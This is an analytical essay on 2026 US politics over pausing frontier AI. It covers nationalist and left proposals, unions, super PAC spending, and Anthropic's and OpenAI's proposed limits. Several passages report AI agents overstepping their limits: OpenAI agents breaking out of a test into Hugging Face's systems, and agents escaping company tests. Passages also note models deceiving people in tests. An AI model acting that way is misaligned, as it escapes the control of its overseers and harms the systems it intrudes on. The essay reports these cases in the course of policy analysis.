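| Sarah Huckabee Sanders, governor | – | Defended state powers; endorsed AI dominance | – |
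| Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House | – | Rejected a moratorium because of China | – |

The people on the nationalist right who have gone furthest toward supporting a pause hold no office. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would test their support, because it would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and forbid companies to train advanced systems until that department had its staff and rules in place. Conservatives who dislike federal agencies may find this hard to accept. The sponsors named in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* are Democrats and Sanders, an independent.

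Hawley is the most powerful of the nationalists calling for a halt of any kind. He demanded a data-centre moratorium eight days after his party's defeat in the midterms, in a short social-media post that also asked Republicans to defund Planned Parenthood and suspend the petrol tax. Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) described his reasons as unclear and suggested he might be trying to repair the party's image. It also gave the free-market objection that politicians who failed to modernise the electricity grid were now blaming data centres for high bills, and would sacrifice long-term growth for votes.

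Hawley had been attacking the industry for more than a year before the post. In June 2026 he criticised AI's "cheerleaders" in front of the Teamsters union (Axios, 2026, *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda*). In September he and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

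Even so, Hawley mostly wants to steer AI. In *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, his office quotes his promise to "bend the arc of this technology" towards the nation, families and labour. At the September hearing he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and that the companies should stop talking about the end of the world and accept responsibility for their products. The bill he announced would make companies liable for recklessly designing AI agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. Prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

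Liability might slow the companies by making them more careful, but it doesn't limit what they may train. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compared the idea to making car manufacturers pay when robbers escape in their cars. The objection is fair when a criminal misuses an obedient tool, but weaker when an agent breaks into a company's systems without being told to. Hawley's recklessness test would also spare a careful manufacturer. At the same hearing, two other Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed the need to keep up with China. RedState noted that Hawley was at odds with much of his party.

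Moran's bill comes closest to a binding slowdown, although sponsoring it does not make him a nationalist. He introduced it in July 2026 with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

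These conditions leave a large gap. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The breach that preceded the bill, in which an OpenAI agent got into the AI platform Hugging Face, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A company could also keep training a successor until it had a product to sell.

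### Should AI safety advocates rely on these allies?

After NatCon, excerpts from The Verge's report led to a long thread on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. The thread, *maga speakers at natcon were mostly against ai*, became a dispute about whether such people should ally with national conservatives.

One participant in favour said that allies don't have to agree about everything, and that it would be enough if conservatives supported "stop building AGI" for whatever reason. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can.) Another pointed out that the United States had allied with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Miller, who joined the discussion, argued that conservatives had influence in Washington, and that conservative voices for a pause were the best answer to the investors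 and officials urging Trump to speed up.

The main opponent, who writes as dr_s, thought such an alliance would not last. In his view, many of the complaints at NatCon were really that AI "does not agree with me politically", and a company could satisfy most of the critics by releasing a right-wing model. He also thought the movement was more loyal to Trump than to any principle, which gave it "a single point of failure". He said he would trust the Catholic Church more, because its views were more coherent.

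Miller asked him how many Trump supporters he had spoken to about AI. He replied that he was relying on the article's quotations and the movement's record on other issues. That is a weak basis for predicting what individuals will do, though a movement's record is surely relevant to an alliance with it.

Another critic doubted that nationalists, some of whom want to leave the United Nations, would support joint control of computing power with China. He added that nationalists tended to lose to the tech right and to foreign-policy hawks when Trump had to choose. They could still tip evenly matched campaigns, such as the one against the ban on state AI laws.

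The two sides disagreed partly because they wanted the alliance for different purposes. The slogan is almost enough for someone who thinks an American ban would be worth having on its own, since a nationalist and a safety researcher could vote for the same domestic law. But someone who thinks only an international halt would work has to care a great deal about the nationalists' reasons, because those reasons determine which clauses the nationalists will reject.

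Events since then have favoured each side on different points. The fear about loyalty looks overstated for the leaders. Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax, and Bannon called for restrictions the next day. Hawley proposed his liability rules that month and the data-centre moratorium in November. The fear may still be justified for their followers, and a poll of the same Republicans before and after Trump's post would help settle that. Bannon's reliance on executive action also makes his approach depend entirely on Trump, the single point of failure dr_s had in mind.

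The critics were right about Bannon on China. The audience was friendly and the previous speaker had proposed a treaty, but Bannon asked for a quarantine.

Nationalists could soon cast deciding votes, since Democrats will be four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster in the new Senate. Hawley could plausibly be one of the four votes for a data-centre moratorium. But if Trump vetoed it and every senator voted on the override, Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans.

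## Do the populist left and the unions want a pause?

The populist left has gone further towards a pause than any other group in Congress. Its best-known figure, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, has sponsored one bill to halt the construction of data centres and another to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Many other Democrats prefer regulation. Unions have mostly fought over how employers use AI, which a pause on new models would not settle.

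### Who owns AI, and who loses by it

Sanders's argument begins with the owners of AI. Bowden, in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, quotes a December 2025 television interview in which Sanders named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel and asked, "Do you think they're staying up nights worrying about working people?" He expects such men to keep most of what AI earns and to spend some of it on politics. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that Sanders's office warned in October 2025 that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, which is well over half of all jobs in the country.

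Sanders likes to use tech billionaires' words against them. The findings in his data-centre bill pair Musk's claim that AI and robots will replace all jobs with his fortune of about $827 billion, and Bill Gates's claim that humans "won't be needed for most things" with his $101 billion. This is good populist rhetoric, and it lets Sanders avoid making a forecast himself. But executives who predict that their products will replace everyone may be trying to impress investors.

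Sanders also fears that AI will escape human control, and this is the only one of his complaints that clearly calls for a pause. A government could deal with concentrated wealth by taxing it or taking a share, as Sanders proposed in June 2026. His bill would give the public half of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax on their stock, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The press release, Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, puts the fund at $7 trillion, and Gioino puts the payment to Americans at $1,000 a year.

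That plan could make a pause politically harder. If all 340 million or so Americans received the money, it would cost $340 billion a year, just under 5% of the fund. If a pause then halved the companies' share prices, the same rate of payout would cut each person's cheque from $1,000 to $500. Voters who now have nothing to lose from a pause would have a stake in the industry's growth, and a future government would have to explain the smaller cheques.

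### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders introduced the moratorium bill in the Senate on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York promoted it with him. *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the official text, lists no other senator as a sponsor. The bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

The U.S. Senate draft covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts (roughly what 16,000 American homes use) and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. It would bar work from starting on new sites of either kind or continuing on half-built ones.

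The moratorium also forbids "upgrading" existing sites, so it would slow AI more than its name suggests. If a court ruled that replacing old chips with new ones counted as upgrading, companies would have to train on ageing equipment while their models needed more and more computing power.

Before construction could resume, Congress would have to pass laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before release;
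- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public;
- keep new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment;
- let affected communities refuse a data centre;
- deny data centres any government subsidy;
- ensure that new sites create union jobs.

A company could meet some of these conditions by spending money. Preventing job displacement would be harder, since replacing labour is much of what investors are paying for. The conditions also have less legal force than they appear to, because a later Congress could end the moratorium without meeting any of them. They are better understood as the left's opening offer in a negotiation. Most of them concern who gains from AI and who pays for it, and if the industry agreed to enough of them, building would resume.

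The bill also partly addresses the worry about China. It would ban exports of chips for AI data centres, or for training AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country had such laws in March 2026, so the ban would have applied to Britain and Japan as well as China. But China makes its own chips, and American allies would surely object.

Gizmodo rightly gave Sanders's bill little chance of passing under Trump, but the bill did establish a position. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) described it as a marker for the populist left, and within months Democrats around the country were campaigning against data centres.

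### The ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until the new federal department had rules in force and a process for reviewing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

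The early summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar sets the threshold at matching human ability and includes any system that could easily be modified to reach that level. A second test covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Three weeks later, ABC News described the threshold only as exceeding human ability.

The difference could determine whether the ban covers a product already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

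Another clause would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Researchers have often caught existing models deceiving people in tests, so a strict reading would ban a good deal of current AI. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The department would have to define these characteristics much more narrowly for the bill to match his description.

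The bill would require companies to submit plans to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing a model and to get its approval before releasing one. Officials would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill would therefore cover unreleased models like the one involved in the Hugging Face breach.

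Individuals who broke the ban or evaded the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the firm.

The weakest part of the design is how the pause ends. It lasts until the department has written its rules, so its length depends on the department's secretary, whom the president nominates. A president who disliked the pause could nominate someone willing to issue lenient rules within weeks. If the Senate refused to confirm that nominee, the pause would continue. Sanders's supporters might welcome that, but the industry could fairly complain that nobody was trying to write the rules it had to satisfy.

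The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would take effect without them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to this, but he answered that no other industry gets to set safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against voluntary commitments, but it does not address the possibility that a foreign rival would keep developing it.

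Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who thought humanity was on course for catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI shares the sponsors' fear of superintelligence but did not endorse it. Steinhauser praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

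### Where Democrats divide

The Senate Commerce Committee has not acted on the bill since September. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers.

On 2 December he prepared the ground with a Senate speech declaring AI a national emergency. The declaration has no legal effect because only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports his main argument, that the health department would close a restaurant that made its customers sick, yet Congress lets companies release a product that experts warn could wipe out humanity. He allowed that his critics might be right and AI might turn out well, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry."

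This argument can work even if a catastrophe is unlikely, provided that a pause would do little harm compared with the harm it might prevent. Sanders's opponents deny that it would, and they would count delayed medicines and a possible Chinese lead among the harms. Sanders would need to say more about those harms to persuade anyone who thinks the chance of disaster is very small.

He also relied on public opinion. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports his claims that 70% of Americans oppose data centres in their communities, that 81% think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI, and that 46 of 47 communities had voted for moratoria or limits on data centres, a higher count than Ballotpedia's. None of these figures measures support for pausing AI. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll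 that would have supported his case better, in which about two in three Americans said there was at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity.

Progressives want the party's next presidential candidates to adopt the ban. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said in September (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Stan reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat in November, has supported similar proposals, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026).

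Others have stopped well short of that. Ro Khanna, a California congressman usually considered a progressive, asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Two governors who may run for president chose regulation. Gavin Newsom of California ordered his officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore of Maryland published a regulatory plan. Common Dreams noted that Josh Gottheimer, a moderate New Jersey congressman, proposed voluntary standards on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. The moderate senators Mark Warner of Virginia and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania reportedly rejected the data-centre moratorium.

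A Democratic majority is therefore far from a majority for a pause. Sanders, Warren and El-Sayed are three of the 60 votes a bill needs in the Senate. Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee, where he can hold hearings on lost jobs, but his bill went to the Commerce Committee. Whether the bill gets a vote will depend mostly on other Democrats.

### The left that doubts AI works

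Some of the industry's fiercest critics on the left have little interest in a pause because they think AI is far less capable than its makers claim. An influential 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. People who accept that description tend to regard talk of superintelligence as advertising. The paper also warned about energy use, bias and the concentration of resources, which remain common complaints on the left.

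Such a reader has reason to support rules on working conditions, copyright and electricity, and perhaps a data-centre moratorium. To them, a ban on superintelligence looks like a waste of effort, or worse, because calling for one repeats the companies' boasts. The breaches and mathematical results of 2026 have made this position much harder to defend. AI can still be overrated for a particular job, such as giving legal advice, while being dangerous in a cyberattack.

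Sanders can reasonably reply to a convinced sceptic that if the companies can't build superintelligence, a law against building it wouldn't hurt the public. The sceptic could answer that pursuing the law would take time. Congress passes few laws, and unions that spend a year on superintelligence may not get the copyright rule they need now.

### What unions want depends on what their members do

Unions exist to bargain with employers, and their demands on AI up to 2025 reflected that. They asked for a say in how employers use AI, training for their members, and payment when AI uses their members' work. Fear of AI has grown so quickly in 2026 that some unions may have moved closer to Sanders's position, but their members' interests still differ as much as before.

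The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, has members on both sides of the data-centre dispute. Its affiliates represent teachers and actors as well as the electricians and pipefitters who build the sites. In 2023 it formed a partnership with Microsoft to bring workers' views into the design of AI. In 2025 it began a campaign for bargaining rights, transparency and protection from harmful uses of AI at work. Every affiliate can share those aims, but a call to halt construction would set some affiliates against others.

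Teachers could support a pause with little to lose, since their jobs don't depend on companies like OpenAI training new models. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly. Yet in 2025 her union agreed to run an academy that trains teachers to use AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreement suggests that the union expects its members to work with AI for a long time, though it doesn't show that the union gave up any demand in return for the money.

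The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers and warehouse workers and do not belong to the AFL-CIO, have concentrated on driverless vehicles. They backed California bills to require a human in heavy self-driving trucks, but Newsom vetoed one in 2023 and another in 2024. A pause on frontier AI might not help these drivers much, because driverless trucks run on specialised systems that a company could keep improving while OpenAI and Anthropic paused.

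Hollywood's writers and actors held long strikes in 2023, partly over AI. The Writers Guild won rules that stop studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or forcing writers to use AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a requirement that studios get performers' consent to use digital copies of them and pay them for it. Both contracts still let studios use AI, even though union members feared being replaced by it and the unions were at the height of their bargaining power.

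The building trades have the most to lose from the moratorium. Data centres have given electricians, ironworkers and pipefitters a great deal of work, and the bill would stop it at once. In return, once construction resumed, the bill would require sites to pay prevailing wages, use registered apprenticeships and sign project labour agreements, which set terms for a whole site before work begins and usually favour union labour. But an electrician in the middle of a two-year job may not want to lose it in exchange for better jobs at some unknown later date.

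A pause on training would hurt construction workers less directly than a halt to building data centres, because companies could still build sites for running existing models. A coalition would be more likely to win the building trades' support, or at least avoid their opposition, if it targeted training or chips rather than construction. But it would then give up the local campaigns against data centres that have brought the left its victories so far.

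### Could mass unemployment bring about a ban?

Unions might become far more radical if AI destroyed jobs quickly. In the philosophy article *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) propose using the resulting anger to win a long-lasting ban on research into advanced AI.

Sterri and Skjelbred begin with a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who argued that people will not support a ban until they have seen AI do harm. On this view, safety work that prevents small accidents might make a ban less likely, so it may be better to let some accidents happen and use them to build support for one. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this is ethical. They also doubt that it would work, because a company can dismiss a minor accident as a glitch, a major one may come too late to help, and there may be no warning at all.

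They argue that lost jobs are harder to explain away. Unemployment would bring in unions, and perhaps small businesses and employers' groups, none of which usually take part in debates about AI safety. Labour movements also have more experience than safety groups in organising across borders, which an international ban would require. Frightened workers would demand that governments freeze AI at its current level, and the freeze would incidentally protect humanity from more dangerous systems.

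The plan works only if the losses come fast. When they come slowly, workers find other jobs or blame themselves for not learning new skills, and elites can calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might, for now, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income.

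The proposal addresses a real weakness in the coalition for a pause: few people base their vote on AI. Millions of sudden redundancies would change that in a way no open letter could. But the plan requires the safety movement to oppose almost everything unions want, and then to lead those same unions. To manage this, the proposal suggests that one group speed up automation while another builds the alliance. It also acknowledges that the plan might defeat itself if it became known, and it has now been published in a journal that any union official can read.

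They also concede that high unemployment could produce an authoritarian backlash, bring countries closer to war and increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. Each of these would make an international ban harder to agree on. They believe a movement could find the right amount of unrest, but nobody can control an economy that precisely.

The events of 2026 also count against Sterri and Skjelbred's view that unemployment is more likely than accidents to bring about a pause. Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban after AI agents had broken out of company tests, not after mass layoffs. Sterri and Skjelbred expected automation to come before serious danger because investors need to see products that sell. The models in those breaches were still being tested, which is some evidence for the opposite order. But the breaches have led to a bill that has not left committee,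 so accidents have not yet been enough to bring about a pause either.

The weakest step in the argument is from losing a job to wanting a ban on research. If an employer replaced an accountant with GPT-6 Astra and Congress paused frontier development the next day, Astra would still be doing her job. She would gain more from a law against using AI in accounting, or from two years' salary. Sterri and Skjelbred think a ban on deployment would be weak and temporary, and they may be right, but she still has most reason to demand one.

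But a pause would protect her colleague, who still has a job and expects to lose it to the next model. The natural supporters of a pause are therefore workers who expect to lose their jobs soon. There may be many of them, since most Americans expect AI to cut jobs. These workers also have more bargaining power than the unemployed.

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers, closed ports on the American East and Gulf coasts for three days in October 2024. Its next contract combined a 62% pay rise over six years with a continued ban on fully automated port equipment, so workers don't always give up their objections to automation in exchange for higher pay. But the union could enforce the ban because its members worked on the docks where the machines would be used, and no union has comparable control over a training run. The ban also covered only the use of the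 equipment in those ports, so its makers remained free to improve it.

Workers who fear AI will probably ask for limits on its use where they have leverage, and for compensation where they have little. The left's programme would make compensation easier to get, since Sanders proposes a share in the companies along with a pause. If the industry wanted to split the coalition, it could accept a modest version of the share to avoid the pause.

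## Which AI companies and investors oppose a pause, and why do some ask for one?

AI founders and investors funded opposing sides in the 2026 elections, so the industry would struggle to offer workers any single bargain. Their dispute is over regulation and has little to do with a pause. None of the leading American developers has asked for a binding halt. Anthropic and OpenAI want limits on how fast or how far AI may advance, and both intend to keep building more capable models under those limits. Steve Bannon suspects the leaders of trying to shut out competitors. Some details of their proposals support his suspicion, but his word "cartel" is a poor description.

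### What each business would lose

How much a business would lose from a pause depends on which activity the pause stopped. The table lists the measure that would probably hurt each business most. Most of it is inferred from how these businesses earn money, since few have published an estimate of their losses.

| Business | Has most to fear from | Why | What it might keep or gain |
|---|---|---|---|
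| Chip makers | A hardwired pause | Factories would stop making their most profitable training chips | Sales of inference-only chips |
| Cloud firms | A data-centre moratorium | They could not add computing power to rent out | Higher rents on the sites they have |
| Venture investors | Any long halt | They paid prices that assume much better models | Start-ups that build on existing models |
| Open-model developers | A training pause with a low ceiling | They give models away and need new ones to stay relevant | Time to catch up, if the ceiling is high |
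| Leading laboratories | A long training pause | They could not sell a better model than their rivals | No bill for the next training run |
| Utilities | A data-centre moratorium | They would lose their largest new customers | Less risk of building power plants nobody needs |

A leading laboratory might make more money during a pause, at least for a while. Suppose it earns $60 billion a year, spends $25 billion running its models and spends $30 billion training new ones. If it stopped training, its profit would rise from $5 billion to $35 billion. But a rival just behind it could keep training up to the legal limit and then sell an equally good model for less. Shareholders would probably also oppose a pause. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and people who bought at that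 price were presumably paying for future models.

Venture investors have fewer other sources of profit. They buy shares in many young companies, expect most to fail, and rely on a few enormous successes to cover the losses. A long pause would remove most of their chances of such a success in frontier AI.

These businesses also disagree with one another. The Business Times reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten export restrictions on technology such as Nvidia's chips. Tighter restrictions would reduce Nvidia's sales and weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

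### The case against stopping

The opponents' most sympathetic argument is about medicine. In his September essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a pause would kill people by delaying their treatment.

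How much the medical argument against a pause should count depends on what the pause prevents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause delayed cures by two years and the cures would have saved ten million lives a year. Twenty million people who might have lived would die, or 0.25% of the eight billion now alive. The pause would save more lives than were lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who thinks a pause would hand the lead to a more reckless developer could reach the opposite answer. But the medical argument can't settle the matter without an estimate of the danger, and Amodei would accept a delay of a year or two.

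Opponents also fear that a halt would concentrate power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that competition "gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, applies the same argument to regulators. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complained that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the officials who would hold its kill switch. This is a serious objection to any law that lets one agency decide who may train frontier models. But very few companies can afford to compete at the frontier now, so the race already concentrates power.

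The oldest objection is that a pause would be hard to enforce. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that the benefits were so large, the costs falling so fast and the developers multiplying so quickly that stopping superintelligence "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Because training keeps getting cheaper, the argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause of several years. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman themselves proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people. This makes it harder for them to object to a pause on these grounds, because checking that every developer respected the limit would take much the same surveillance.

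China is another reason given for opposing a pause. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is only an argument against a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

### How the super PACs worked

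A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, the largest of the AI super PAC networks, borrowed its method from the crypto industry's Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) explains that in 2024 Fairshake built up a huge reserve, attacked candidates who favoured strict rules, and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. Much of the method's effect comes from the threat of spending. If a super PAC visibly ends one politician's career over AI, a hundred others may avoid the subject even if it spends nothing on them.

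Leading the Future began in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The group wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. Public First started some months later to oppose Leading the Future and campaign for stronger safeguards. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it went to elections, though covering a group's other expenses can free other donors' money for campaigns.

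Neither network wants a pause, and NDTV Profit calls both unabashed promoters of AI. Money for AI safety does not always help the left-wing candidates who might vote for a pause. For example, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of Public First's biggest beneficiaries, narrowly beat a progressive challenger in her primary.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In June he ran for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had wanted to make an example of Bores and succeeded in defeating him, but Lasher may be no friendlier to its goals.

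The victory also lost the super PAC some support. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not give again. By October Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated from federal filings and independent race ratings that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The main exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future backed Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the strongly Republican state. The nickname is unlikely to have helped Graham, but she also lost on a night when Democrats won across the country.

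### Forty-one wins out of 48

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races uncalled. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won. Leading the Future's higher win rate overstates its success because it backed many candidates who were going to win anyway.

Suppose 40 of the group's 48 candidates each had a 98% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each had an even chance. The group could then expect about 43 wins without spending anything. Estimating the effect of its money would require comparing its candidates with similar ones who got no help, and nobody has published such a comparison.

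*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes how crypto groups raised their win rates by endorsing candidates who were already likely to win. Of the 39 candidates one such group endorsed in 2024, 32 were incumbents, and 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning. *Election results*, also by White, covers primaries for 88 seats in 2026. Crypto and AI super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but 28% of their money went to the losing side.

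White also reports that crypto and AI spenders were on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive general-election races that news organisations called. Those losses mostly involved crypto spending, which exceeded $64 million in a single Ohio race. Her figures for the lost races include only about $7 million of AI money, over half of it in South Carolina. Public First had one of the few wins, in Colorado. There have been too few close races to tell whether AI money wins or loses votes.

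Spending on safe seats may still help donors who want to stop a law, because they need allies in Congress more than upset victories. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". With 44 Republican senators, opponents can lose three and still block a bill. But candidates can take positions their donors oppose. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favor of state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

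Published totals for the AI groups differ by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge, from federal filings | The two main networks, primaries only |
| $79 million | Stan, from White's tracker | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| At least $117 million | NDTV Profit: $54 million for Leading the Future plus $63 million for Public First | The two networks' wider spending; the second figure is Public First's own |
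| $250 million | White | Crypto and AI together |

The first two figures are consistent, because the $79 million includes general elections and smaller groups such as the conservative Alliance for a Better Future. The gap between $79 million and $117 million is harder to explain. Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission what they spend on advertising for or against federal candidates, but a network's own total may also include state races, general advertising about AI, polling and staff. The money for Donalds accounts for about $2 million of the gap, and neither network has published a breakdown of the rest. $79 million is the safest figure for what AI groups spent on congressional elections.

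The spending figures for South Carolina also differ, but by less. White and NDTV Profit put the total at about $4.1 million, while Stan, who counts two linked super PACs, puts it at $4.8 million.

All these sums are modest next to the more than $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the elections. Fairshake alone spent $166 million.

### The limits that companies ask for

In July 2026 more than a thousand people, many of them employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked governments to help develop the technical and institutional means to keep future advances under human oversight. They did not ask anyone to halt research, according to the Criminal Law Library Blog, so people could sign whether they wanted a pause or hoped never to need one.

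Amodei took up the phrase in September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside companies, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian states. But he said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

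On 30 November he outlined a law. Its most original part would limit the pace of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. A company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days. Safety work would be exempt. Development with older models presumably would be too, so the company could keep training during the wait.

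Another part of Amodei's proposal could amount to a pause. It would let regulators block the training or release of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. If an agency set the threshold just above today's models and demanded proof of safety that nobody could yet supply, development would stop until someone could. With a high threshold, the rule would have no effect for years. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no specific threshold values.

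A draft bill that Anthropic has promoted in Congress is much narrower. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which cites Politico, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. A halt would require an order from federal judges in Washington, and only the Commerce Department could request one. Because the bill applies to individual models, a company could comply with it while building increasingly capable ones.

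OpenAI's proposal came a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Brockman want the industry to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to raise those limits as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. They would allow superintelligence up to some limit, whereas the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would forbid it. They also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. They give no number or date for the limits and do not say who would enforce them.

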